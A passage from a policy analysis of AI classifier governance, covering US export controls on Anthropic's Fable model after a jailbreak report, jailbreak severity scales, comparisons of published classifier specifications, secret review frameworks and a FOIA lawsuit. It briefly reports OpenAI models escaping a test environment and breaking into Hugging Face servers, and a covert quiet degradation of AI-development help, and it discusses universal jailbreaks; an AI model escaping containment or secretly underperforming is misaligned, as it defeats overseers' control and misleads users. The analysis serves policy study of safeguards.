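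In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by not taking its concerns seriously. Several sources in the article say officials had made clear that this release would be the first test case for the June executive order. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", when hours of pleading with the company to cooperate had failed.

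A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It objected that the order followed no transparent process grounded in technical facts, but it did not object to government power as such. Two days before the order, Constantin (2026) had reported on the company's own proposal for such a power in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

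Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down and that Anthropic did not do so. They disagree about whether the company also refused a fix, and no public record settles that. They also disagree about how bad the flaw was, and the available evidence favours Anthropic's view of it.

Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction looked "way out of line" with the report's findings. She thought Fable had given the researchers the kind of help that defenders need from any model. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Nearly 80 security executives and experts also asked the White House in an open letter to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good".

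This evidence is limited because Moussouris received the report from Anthropic, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and most of the letter's signatories had probably not seen what Amazon found. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities, but on 30 June the company acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It added that every other model it tried could do the same.

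Other models had worse breaches and stayed on sale. In April, the British AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level of danger. That would justify the different treatment if the bypass opened up Mythos-level abilities, but Anthropic denies that it did.

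The government may have had another motive for the order. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did drive the order, a new classifier for Fable did not address it.

The documents that could settle these points remain private, including Amazon's report, whatever the other companies found, and any tests the government ran before it acted. The only public account of CAISI's results is Anthropic's one-sentence summary. The House members requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard. Neither the evaluations nor an answer appears to have become public.

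### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no shared way to say how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, alongside a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A finding receives a score on each of four axes:

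- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or attack types that the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level, but if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. The assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is in sight, but may not lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while an SQL injection example (a standard attack on databases)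 taken from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Because capability gain depends on what else is available, a rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the rating would have been high. The same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

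This makes sense for a single finding, since there is little point in recalling a model for providing information that a free tool also provides. But it could be too lenient across a whole industry. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each can point to the others, and the capability gain from any one jailbreak falls towards zero. The rating would then drop even though the danger had spread.

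### The CNAS proposal

CNAS published its paper on 26 June, while Fable was still offline. It also proposes four axes, and they overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the output adds to abilities already available | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests or tasks the technique works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can obtain the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion |
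| How much effort an attack still takes | Ease of weaponisation | – |
| Whether it works for one answer, a conversation or long autonomous work | – | Depth |

The larger difference is that CNAS says who should judge jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the NSA to meet model developers every month and run a standing process for new jailbreaks. Staff would reproduce a reported attack, try it on models from across the industry, rate it and coordinate the government's response. The response would depend on the risk, ranging from a patch to limiting access to users with verified identities to shutting off public access. Anthropic's draft does not specify who assigns the score or who may raise it.

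The NSA is a debatable choice. It knows more about cyberattacks than almost any other body, but it would be judging the safeguards of a product it depends on. It uses Mythos, and Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers help it do so in operations against adversaries.

### Would a standard have changed the outcome?

Amazon's finding would have scored CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison tests are accurate and it added nothing to what other models could do, but near the top for capability gain if Sacks was right that it opened up the full abilities of Mythos. Using a scale doesn't settle which description is correct. Somebody both sides trust has to run the technique on Fable and on its rivals, and that did not happen before the order went out in June, less than 24 hours after Amazon's call.

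Anthropic is also not a neutral author, because its draft lets capability gain override the other criteria, and its own defence rested on capability gain. CNAS separately arrived at a similar criterion, which suggests the idea is sound, but officials who already distrusted Anthropic would have been unlikely to accept its score.

The standing process would have had a better chance because CAISI, already equipped to reproduce the attack, could have told officials within days, perhaps hours, whether GPT-5.5 did the same thing. Officials might still have acted before getting the result, since they were complaining partly that Anthropic did not take them seriously, but they would have had to explain why they ignored their own testers.

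Progress since July has mostly come from industry. In August, Adam Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers still dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. Gleave sees the problem from the reporting side, since he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system like CVSS, the security industry's common scale for software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does. It does not bind the Commerce Department, which could still send another private letter without scoring the jailbreak.

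## What do published classifier specifications tell the public?

In early July 2026, alongside its jailbreak scale, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifier is supposed to block and allow. Such a list is a specification, meaning a public description of a classifier's policy. Anyone can read the cyber list before asking a question, or object to a particular entry, whereas the NNSA's nuclear indicators are still unpublished.

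### Anthropic's four cyber categories

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

**Prohibited use** includes ransomware and the use of computers to sabotage physical systems such as power or water. Anthropic says it prohibits these uses because they help attackers far more than defenders, but concedes that this reason fits some entries badly. Defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network, but the company blocks both because they are so common in real attacks.

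**High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission, to test its defences) and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw). Security professionals do both every day. Their work differs from a crime only in who does it and who authorised it, and a classifier that reads text cannot check either. Anthropic expects to block these requests "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The company might therefore change what it blocks once it can verify who its users are.

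**Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic considers this work more useful for defence than for attack and expects to allow many requests for it, but still blocks "a large fraction".

**Benign use** includes debugging and taking malware apart to see how it works. These tasks improve security with almost no chance of abuse, so Anthropic does not intend to block them and regards any blocks as probable false positives.

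Most of the blocked requests in the low-risk category fall within the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier gets answers only to requests that were probably harmless anyway. But it makes the specification much less useful to honest users. Someone with a low-risk request learns only that Fable may or may not answer, because Anthropic does not publish what fraction of these requests it blocks.

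Anthropic separately lists subjects outside the cyber classifier's scope, including scams that involve no malware, cheating in games, solving captchas and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Other classifiers block some of these subjects and Anthropic considers others harmless, but it does not specify which, so users cannot assume that an out-of-scope subject is allowed.

The hardest distinction to apply concerns vulnerability finding. Anthropic classes it as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they could. It mostly allows the low-risk kind because security professionals and the US government have long held that reporting flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. When a competitor releases a better model, some vulnerability finding therefore changes from high-risk to low-risk, even if nobody edits the specification.

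Anthropic itself also moved this line when it began allowing vulnerability discovery in source code for Fable 5.1. Anyone who relied on the July list for that model would be wrong about one of the list's most important entries. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more easily than Opus 5's.

### Four other approaches

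Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025 (Hugging Face, 2025), is a classifier that anyone can download and put in front of a chatbot. Meta's description, which NVIDIA hosts, lists 14 categories with about a sentence on each. The category for non-violent crimes covers most computer crime with the phrase "cyber crimes (ex: hacking)". Another category covers attempts to misuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Another covers false information about elections, such as the wrong place or time to vote. Meta warns that categories like this one may need up-to-date facts that the classifier lacks.

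Meta based 13 of the categories on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry non-profit. MLCommons also runs AILuminate, which is a benchmark for comparing chatbots, not a refusal classifier. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards by stating what an acceptable answer may contain and what makes an answer unacceptable. For example, a chatbot may describe how people have made or used nerve gas, but may not enable someone to make it. Eight guidelines help human raters with difficult cases. Raters should assume benign intent when a request is truly ambiguous and accept common knowledge unless the user shows malice.

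Anyone could join the MLCommons working group, but most members were researchers and engineers. The contributors include people from NASA, two US national laboratories and the European Commission's AI Office, though it is unclear whether any of them spoke for their employers. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the process had no public comment period and that the guidelines follow American cultural norms. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) covers the first update, and MLCommons's current description still has 12 categories.

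OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, has no fixed categories. OpenAI built it with the chat platform Discord and two safety organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the developer who runs the model supplies a written policy, which the model reads each time it classifies something. That developer can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The public can see the model, but can see the policy only if the developer publishes it.

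Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has nine categories and three verdicts: safe, controversial and unsafe. Controversial requests count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines the "Politically Sensitive Topics" category more narrowly than its name suggests, as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures where this risks deceiving the public or harming society. China has a standard for what chatbots must refuse, but the Qwen team names no official source for the category.

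| | Anthropic's cyber list | Llama Guard 4 | AILuminate | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the categories | Anthropic | Meta, from the MLCommons taxonomy | MLCommons working group | The operator | Alibaba's Qwen team |
| State role disclosed | None in the categories; officials worked on the June retraining | None | Some contributors work for public bodies | None | None |
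| Level of detail | 35 entries in four categories | 14 short definitions | 12 two-sided definitions and eight guidelines | Up to the operator | Nine short definitions |
| Examples | Dozens of named techniques | A few words per category | Several per category, plus sample test prompts | Up to the operator | A few words per category |
| Threshold | Unpublished | Operator can set one | Unpublished | No numerical one; depends on the policy's wording | Strict or loose mode |
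| Error rates | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, whether right or wrong | 69% detection, 11% false positives on English text | Many false positives, by its own account | 46.3% of items right under every policy at once | Combined scores on public test sets |
| Change history | Dated posts | Numbered versions | Numbered versions | Up to the operator | One version so far |
| Address for objections | Email and feedback button | For vulnerabilities | Open working group | The operator | No stated procedure |

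The threshold entry for Llama Guard comes from the previous version. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that an operator can use the probability of the first word in the classifier's output as a score and choose a cut-off for it.

The error rates in the table can't be used to rank the classifiers, because each developer measured something different. In Meta's test, the detection rate was 69% on English text but only 43% across seven other languages. The false positive rate of 11% would make a chatbot withhold one harmless answer in nine in ordinary use, so the test set probably contains many borderline cases. OpenAI's model scored 46.3%, but it got credit only if it was right under every policy in the test. If there were ten policies and its errors were independent, that score would correspond to about 93% accuracy on each.

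The Qwen team reports an average score of 90 out of 100 for its largest model on English prompts, using a measure that combines detection rate and precision. To get this average, the team used whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each test set. Loose mode scored 83 on one set and strict mode 69, while on another set strict mode scored 91 and loose mode 76. The people who labelled the sets followed different policies, so no single setting could match all their labels.

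### One request under five sets of rules

Suppose a programmer pastes in code she wrote herself and asks a chatbot to find any security flaws.

Under Anthropic's July list, whether Fable should help her depends on the flaw. If it is simple and she already knows about it, helping her fix it is benign. Finding a flaw that other models could also find is low-risk dual use, which Fable may or may not allow. If only Fable could find it, the request is high-risk and Fable should refuse. She can't tell in advance which case applies, because she doesn't yet know what is wrong. Owning the code makes little difference, because the classifier can't verify that it is hers. The later rule for Fable 5.1 allows finding the flaw, though the safety margin might still catch her request.

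Llama Guard 4 has no category that clearly covers her question, and it appears safe under the written definitions because she isn't asking for help with a crime. AILuminate's raters would judge the answer rather than the question. They would assume she means well and would probably accept an explanation of the flaw. A complete plan for attacking other people's systems could still violate the guidelines, which prohibit enabling crime with uncommon knowledge even when the user seems innocent.

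With gpt-oss-safeguard, the result depends on who runs it. A software company could permit the request, while a school could prohibit everything to do with hacking. Qwen3Guard's definitions also suggest that the request is safe. If the model classified it as controversial instead, the operator's choice of mode would determine whether it counted as safe or unsafe.

These results come from reading the rules. Trained classifiers may behave quite differently.

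### The gap between the text and the behaviour

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, provide unusually direct evidence of this gap. They work for the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom and tested several classifiers on 665 prompts, mostly from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and a popular forum. About 133 of the prompts were harmful and the rest were harmless. Because gpt-oss-safeguard has no rules of its own, they gave it Llama Guard's policy text. They also made a new classifier, TWGuard, by further training a copy of Llama Guard 3 on local examples while keeping the same policy.

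Three classifiers worked from the same written categories. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 14 harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard about 37 and TWGuard one. TWGuard also caught 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 56% for Llama Guard 3. These differences come from what each model learned in training, including how well it understood Taiwanese slang, so nobody could have predicted them from the policy alone. However, the policy was short, and nobody seems to have tested whether a text as detailed as Anthropic's would make classifiers behave more alike.

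In the same test, Qwen3Guard's strict mode wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. In one, the user asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it meant for Taiwan. Nothing in that request obviously matches the written definition of the political category, which requires deliberate falsehood. Chu and colleagues conclude that Qwen3Guard is too sensitive to politics for everyday conversation in Taiwan.

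The evidence is suggestive but limited. Strict mode flags everything the model classifies as merely controversial, and loose mode made only about a third as many false alarms. Chu and colleagues do not report which category Qwen3Guard assigned to the 18 prompts, or how many other political prompts it let through. They also labelled the data themselves and were promoting a competing classifier. Some raters might read a request to impersonate a president as a request to invent false statements. Still, political speech made up such a large share of the errors that a reader who trusted the narrow definition would probably have been misled.

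A developer can also write a broad political category into a specification. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another classifier, lists "subversive political advocacy", illegal protests, and insults or malicious caricatures of politicians among its risks. Critics can at least quote these entries, whereas they would have to test the classifier to find the same restrictions if it had learned them without anyone writing them down.

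The developers' own reports help explain how a gap arises between a classifier's written policy and its behavior. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data led the model to reclassify some borderline prompts from unsafe to safe, even though the policy text had not changed. OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reads the policy directly. It adds that the model's written reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy, so a plausible explanation of a verdict does not prove that the model followed the policy.

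Outsiders have much less information about Fable. Anthropic presents the July list as "current intended behavior", but Fable's users experience stricter behavior. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells them to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though Fable can help with routine tasks. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text a user never typed can trigger a block.

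According to the same help page, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic doesn't publish its false positive rates, but it notes that they were lowest in those three categories as of September 2026, so the cyber classifier's rate must have been higher.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure false positives. The figure is also an average across all users. If only one session in twenty touched on cybersecurity or biology, the classifiers could interrupt nearly all of those sessions and the figure would still be true. The evidence on harmful requests is better.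 An outside partner found that Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques.

Testers could get a fairer picture by writing many requests for each benign entry on the July list and counting how many of them Fable blocks. No outside group appears to have published such a test. It would be fairly cheap and, unlike tests of the prohibited entries, would not require anyone to ask for malware.

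### A restriction that users could not see

A specification covers only the classifiers its author chooses to describe. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's system card mentioned that the model would recognise requests about developing frontier AI and make its help less effective. The user got no notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

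Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes both the apology and the promise. He welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category altogether. The help page now describes the category as a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building systems that spread training across many machines.

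Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible one could be narrower and produce very few false positives. The point about robustness is reasonable, but the claim about invisible safeguards is hard to check, because a researcher who gets a poor answer will probably blame the model or her own prompt and won't report an error she cannot see. Anthropic had disclosed this restriction, though deep in a long document. If a company disclosed nothing, outsiders would have to notice that a model was unusually bad at one subject and then show that this was deliberate.

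### Does the detail help attackers?

Publishing a specification gives attackers some help. Anthropic's list shows that Fable should help with debugging and with taking malware apart, so an attacker knows to disguise harmful requests as those tasks. Detailed policy information may well have helped the government testers who found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's earlier classifiers, but their access to scores and unprotected models was probably far more useful.

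The July list contains no scores or thresholds. It names techniques that any introductory security course covers, such as phishing and privilege escalation, but does not explain how to carry them out. An attacker can learn where the boundary lies by sending requests and watching for the fallback notice. This is more precise than any published description, though Anthropic may notice someone who does it often. Meta reveals far more, because anyone can download Llama Guard and attack it in private as often as they like. Meta acknowledges that such attacks may succeed.

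MLCommons publishes its definitions and sample prompts but keeps the official test prompts and the make-up of its automatic evaluator confidential, mainly to stop developers from tuning their products to the test. The same division would suit a refusal classifier, with the categories and examples public and the scores and test prompts private. It would work less well for the nuclear list, where even the name of an indicator might reveal sensitive information.

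The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold false positive rates. If Anthropic announced that Fable wrongly blocks, say, 8% of debugging requests, an attacker would learn almost nothing from the figure, but it would help programmers decide whether to use the model.

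## How much of the policy can be kept secret?

Neither the NNSA's nuclear indicators nor Anthropic's thresholds are public, and few people would want them to be. Since June 2026, the US government has also kept secret most of its procedure for reviewing new models before release. That is harder to defend, because the reasons for hiding a bomb design may not justify hiding which office approves a new category.

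### Four possible secrets

The nuclear classifier is based on four things: dangerous facts about weapons (such as a component's dimensions), the NNSA's indicators, Anthropic's rules and threshold, and a procedure in which particular people proposed entries, settled disagreements and approved the result. The two organisations could keep any of these secret and still publish the others.

| Reason for secrecy | Facts | Indicators | Rules and thresholds | Procedure and participants |
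|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text would help someone build a weapon | Strong | Sometimes strong | Weak | None |
| Attackers would learn what to avoid | – | Strong | Moderate | Very weak |
| Developers would train their models to pass the test | – | Moderate | Strong for test questions | None |
| Companies supplied the information in confidence | – | Weak | Moderate | Strong for customers' names |

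The second reason is the most common. It is a strong reason to keep indicators such as the NNSA's secret, but a weaker one for thresholds. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 0.7, knowing that number helps only an attacker who can see the scores of their own requests. Knowing that an agency has 30 days to comment on a model doesn't help anyone get a harmful answer.

Participants' names are a partial exception. If a model is good at hacking, a list of the organisations with early access to it would also help thieves find it.

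### What the executive order classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold applies to a model's overall abilities, whereas a classifier's threshold applies to a single request. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting several other officials, but the wording allows two readings of what he determines. Most readers think he decides which models are covered. Ted Budd,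 a Republican senator, wrote in a letter that the director decides when to share test results with developers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers that lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports usually describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

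One clause bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But the clause limits only that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Fable and Mythos ten days later without contradicting the order.

The order classifies only the benchmarking. Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could train on leaked questions, and the tests may reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most important. But classification also hides poor work. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute points out that outsiders cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the tests, has lost a third of its staff.

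The secret threshold also leaves developers uncertain. In PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary process but worried that the order is vague about how models are chosen. A developer can ask the government about its own model but cannot work out the answer in advance.

### How a model review reaches the safeguards

The order provides for reviews of models and does not mention refusal classifiers, but a review can still change what a classifier blocks.

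Officials may see the safeguards together with the model. Anthropic promised this when the June export controls ended. At a White House meeting in August, officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A model that close to release will usually have its classifiers attached.

The result may also depend on whether the testers leave the classifiers on. Suppose a model completes 60% of the hacking tasks in a test with its classifier off, but only 5% with it on. If the threshold for a covered model were 30%, the model would be covered only if it were tested with the classifier off. If testers left classifiers on, a developer could avoid designation by making its classifier stricter. The order refers to the capabilities of models, which suggests testing with classifiers off, but the public text is not explicit.

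Finally, officials who dislike what they find can ask for changes, and a classifier is much quicker to retrain than the model behind it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) places the framework in a series of contacts between the government and AI developers. After its June talks with Anthropic, the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6's public debut on 9 July. The reviews are voluntary, but what happened to Fable gives developers a reason to cooperate.

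If a company tightens a category after such a review, its users will notice more refusals but will have no way to tell whether the company or the government wanted them. The order calls for nondisclosure requirements to protect what companies show the government. It is not public whether the framework also stops companies from disclosing what officials asked for.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, and officials went through it with companies the next day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that only participating companies would get the details.

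Axios nevertheless learned some of the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings. A covered frontier model is a closed one (the developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither term has a clear definition. The framework excludes open models and expressly does not restrict them after release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited. Officials from several offices conduct the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

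None of these details would help anyone attack a computer or get past a classifier, but some matter a great deal to outsiders. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limit on employees to mean that a company's staff might lose access to their model while the government examines it. That could slow the company's research for a month, so a developer would want to know about it before volunteering.

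Smaller labs and developers of open models told Nolan that the framework could strengthen the largest companies. Customers may prefer a closed model that looks "government-approved", even though the government has promised no such approval. Companies that work with open models do not know whether they could submit one. Others saw an advantage in being left out, since companies trying to catch up would face fewer obligations. None of them had read the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies that officials did not brief might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms.

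Foreign governments have a similar problem. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to the British AI Security Institute, which has tested American companies' safeguards before release.

The objections came from both left and right. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the reasoning behind each evaluation would stay hidden along with the criteria.

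### The case for keeping it private

Officials have given the public few reasons for keeping the document private. One told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" a document to everyone, which is true of most government papers and doesn't explain why this one should stay private. When Trump signed the order, the White House stressed how limited it was and said that oversight of all new models would chill free speech and innovation. A narrow, voluntary programme arguably needs less public scrutiny than a licensing system. But if the programme is that narrow, publishing its text would be the easiest way to reassure critics who call it licensing.

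A Semafor columnist offers a better defence, comparing AI to aviation in the 1920s, when nobody yet knew how to make flying safe and the rules took decades to develop. On this view, the government has no mature set of safety rules to hide. The columnist's argument is that the reviews serve in practice to give the government a head start on new cyber abilities, for both attack and defence, and that any government would keep that knowledge to itself.

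The need for a head start is a convincing reason to keep test results secret. If the NSA learns that a model can break into a common type of router, it will want time to protect American networks before anyone else finds out, and it may also want to use the flaw itself. But the rules for submitting a model reveal none of these findings, so the need for a head start is not a reason to classify the rules.

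The policy's immaturity is a weaker reason for secrecy. A government might reasonably fear that publishing an early draft would make it harder to change, because companies would plan around it and critics would attack every revision. But early drafts benefit most from criticism, and the administration evidently agreed, since it asked three companies for comments. Those companies had an interest in rules that suited them. Semafor's columnist concedes that secrecy does not inspire confidence, and notes that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

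### The halt at CAISI

In June, officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised its report. In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

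The pause covered more than the work the order makes secret. The order classifies tests of cyber abilities, but the centre's page under its new name, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations, including ones on biosecurity and chemical weapons. Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American developers avoid unsafe products.

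Some reports did appear after the pause. NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July CAISI and the British institute published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to the Commerce Department about the pause, quotes the evaluation's finding that Kimi's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

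Attackers can learn from that sentence that a powerful model will help them, which is the kind of information secrecy is supposed to keep from them. The two institutes published it anyway, presumably because they thought the warning outweighed the risk. It is reasonable to treat American models differently. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, so reporting that they are weak reveals little, while the developer of a closed model can fix a fault before others learn of it. This justifies delaying publication only until the fix is ready.

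The halt also affects what the public can know about classifiers. While the centre publishes nothing about American models, people will have to learn the centre's verdicts from the companies, as they did with Fable in June.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that opposes authoritarian tendencies in American government, tried to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. The group wrote to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September, after none had produced a record. Its *Complaint* (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to search for the records by 15 September and to hand them over, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month.

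In its complaint, Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants, the criteria for granting access and the legal authority for the whole arrangement. The request also covers GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse, created under the same order, through which government and industry coordinate the repair of software flaws. Protect Democracy does not ask for classified information, and it expressly leaves out the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models.

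Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that a late answer would be nearly worthless, because new models were passing through the review every few weeks and California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. The complaint also compares the rules for submitting models with the reports on a July attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on how its safeguards failed, and outside evaluators had published their own reports. These describe a real attack in detail, so they surely contain more of use to an attacker than the submission rules would.

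In mid-September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government said it would release nothing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the accompanying index, which describes each withheld record.

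| Withheld records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| A draft executive order of 24 May, cited for the legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI labs naming approved trusted partners | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

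Judging by these descriptions, all 60 pages concern procedure, participants or legal authority. The index describes no record as containing weapons facts, indicators or classifier rules, though the framework may well refer to the classified threshold.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the messages. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and the names would also be useful to a thief. These reasons support removing the names, but they don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

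The national security claim for the framework is harder to accept. The exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified, and staff from several companies had seen it. Officials may have classified it after someone requested it, which is allowed under stricter conditions. They also claim that they cannot reasonably separate out any part for release. That claim would have to cover any passages that only restate the published order.

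Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Even if Protect Democracy wins everything in the narrowed request, the public will learn only the rules of the review, not what happened in any particular case. The request does not cover records of what officials told a company to change, so a user whose question Fable refuses would not know whether the government had asked for that refusal.

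## What did governments do with their influence over content moderation?

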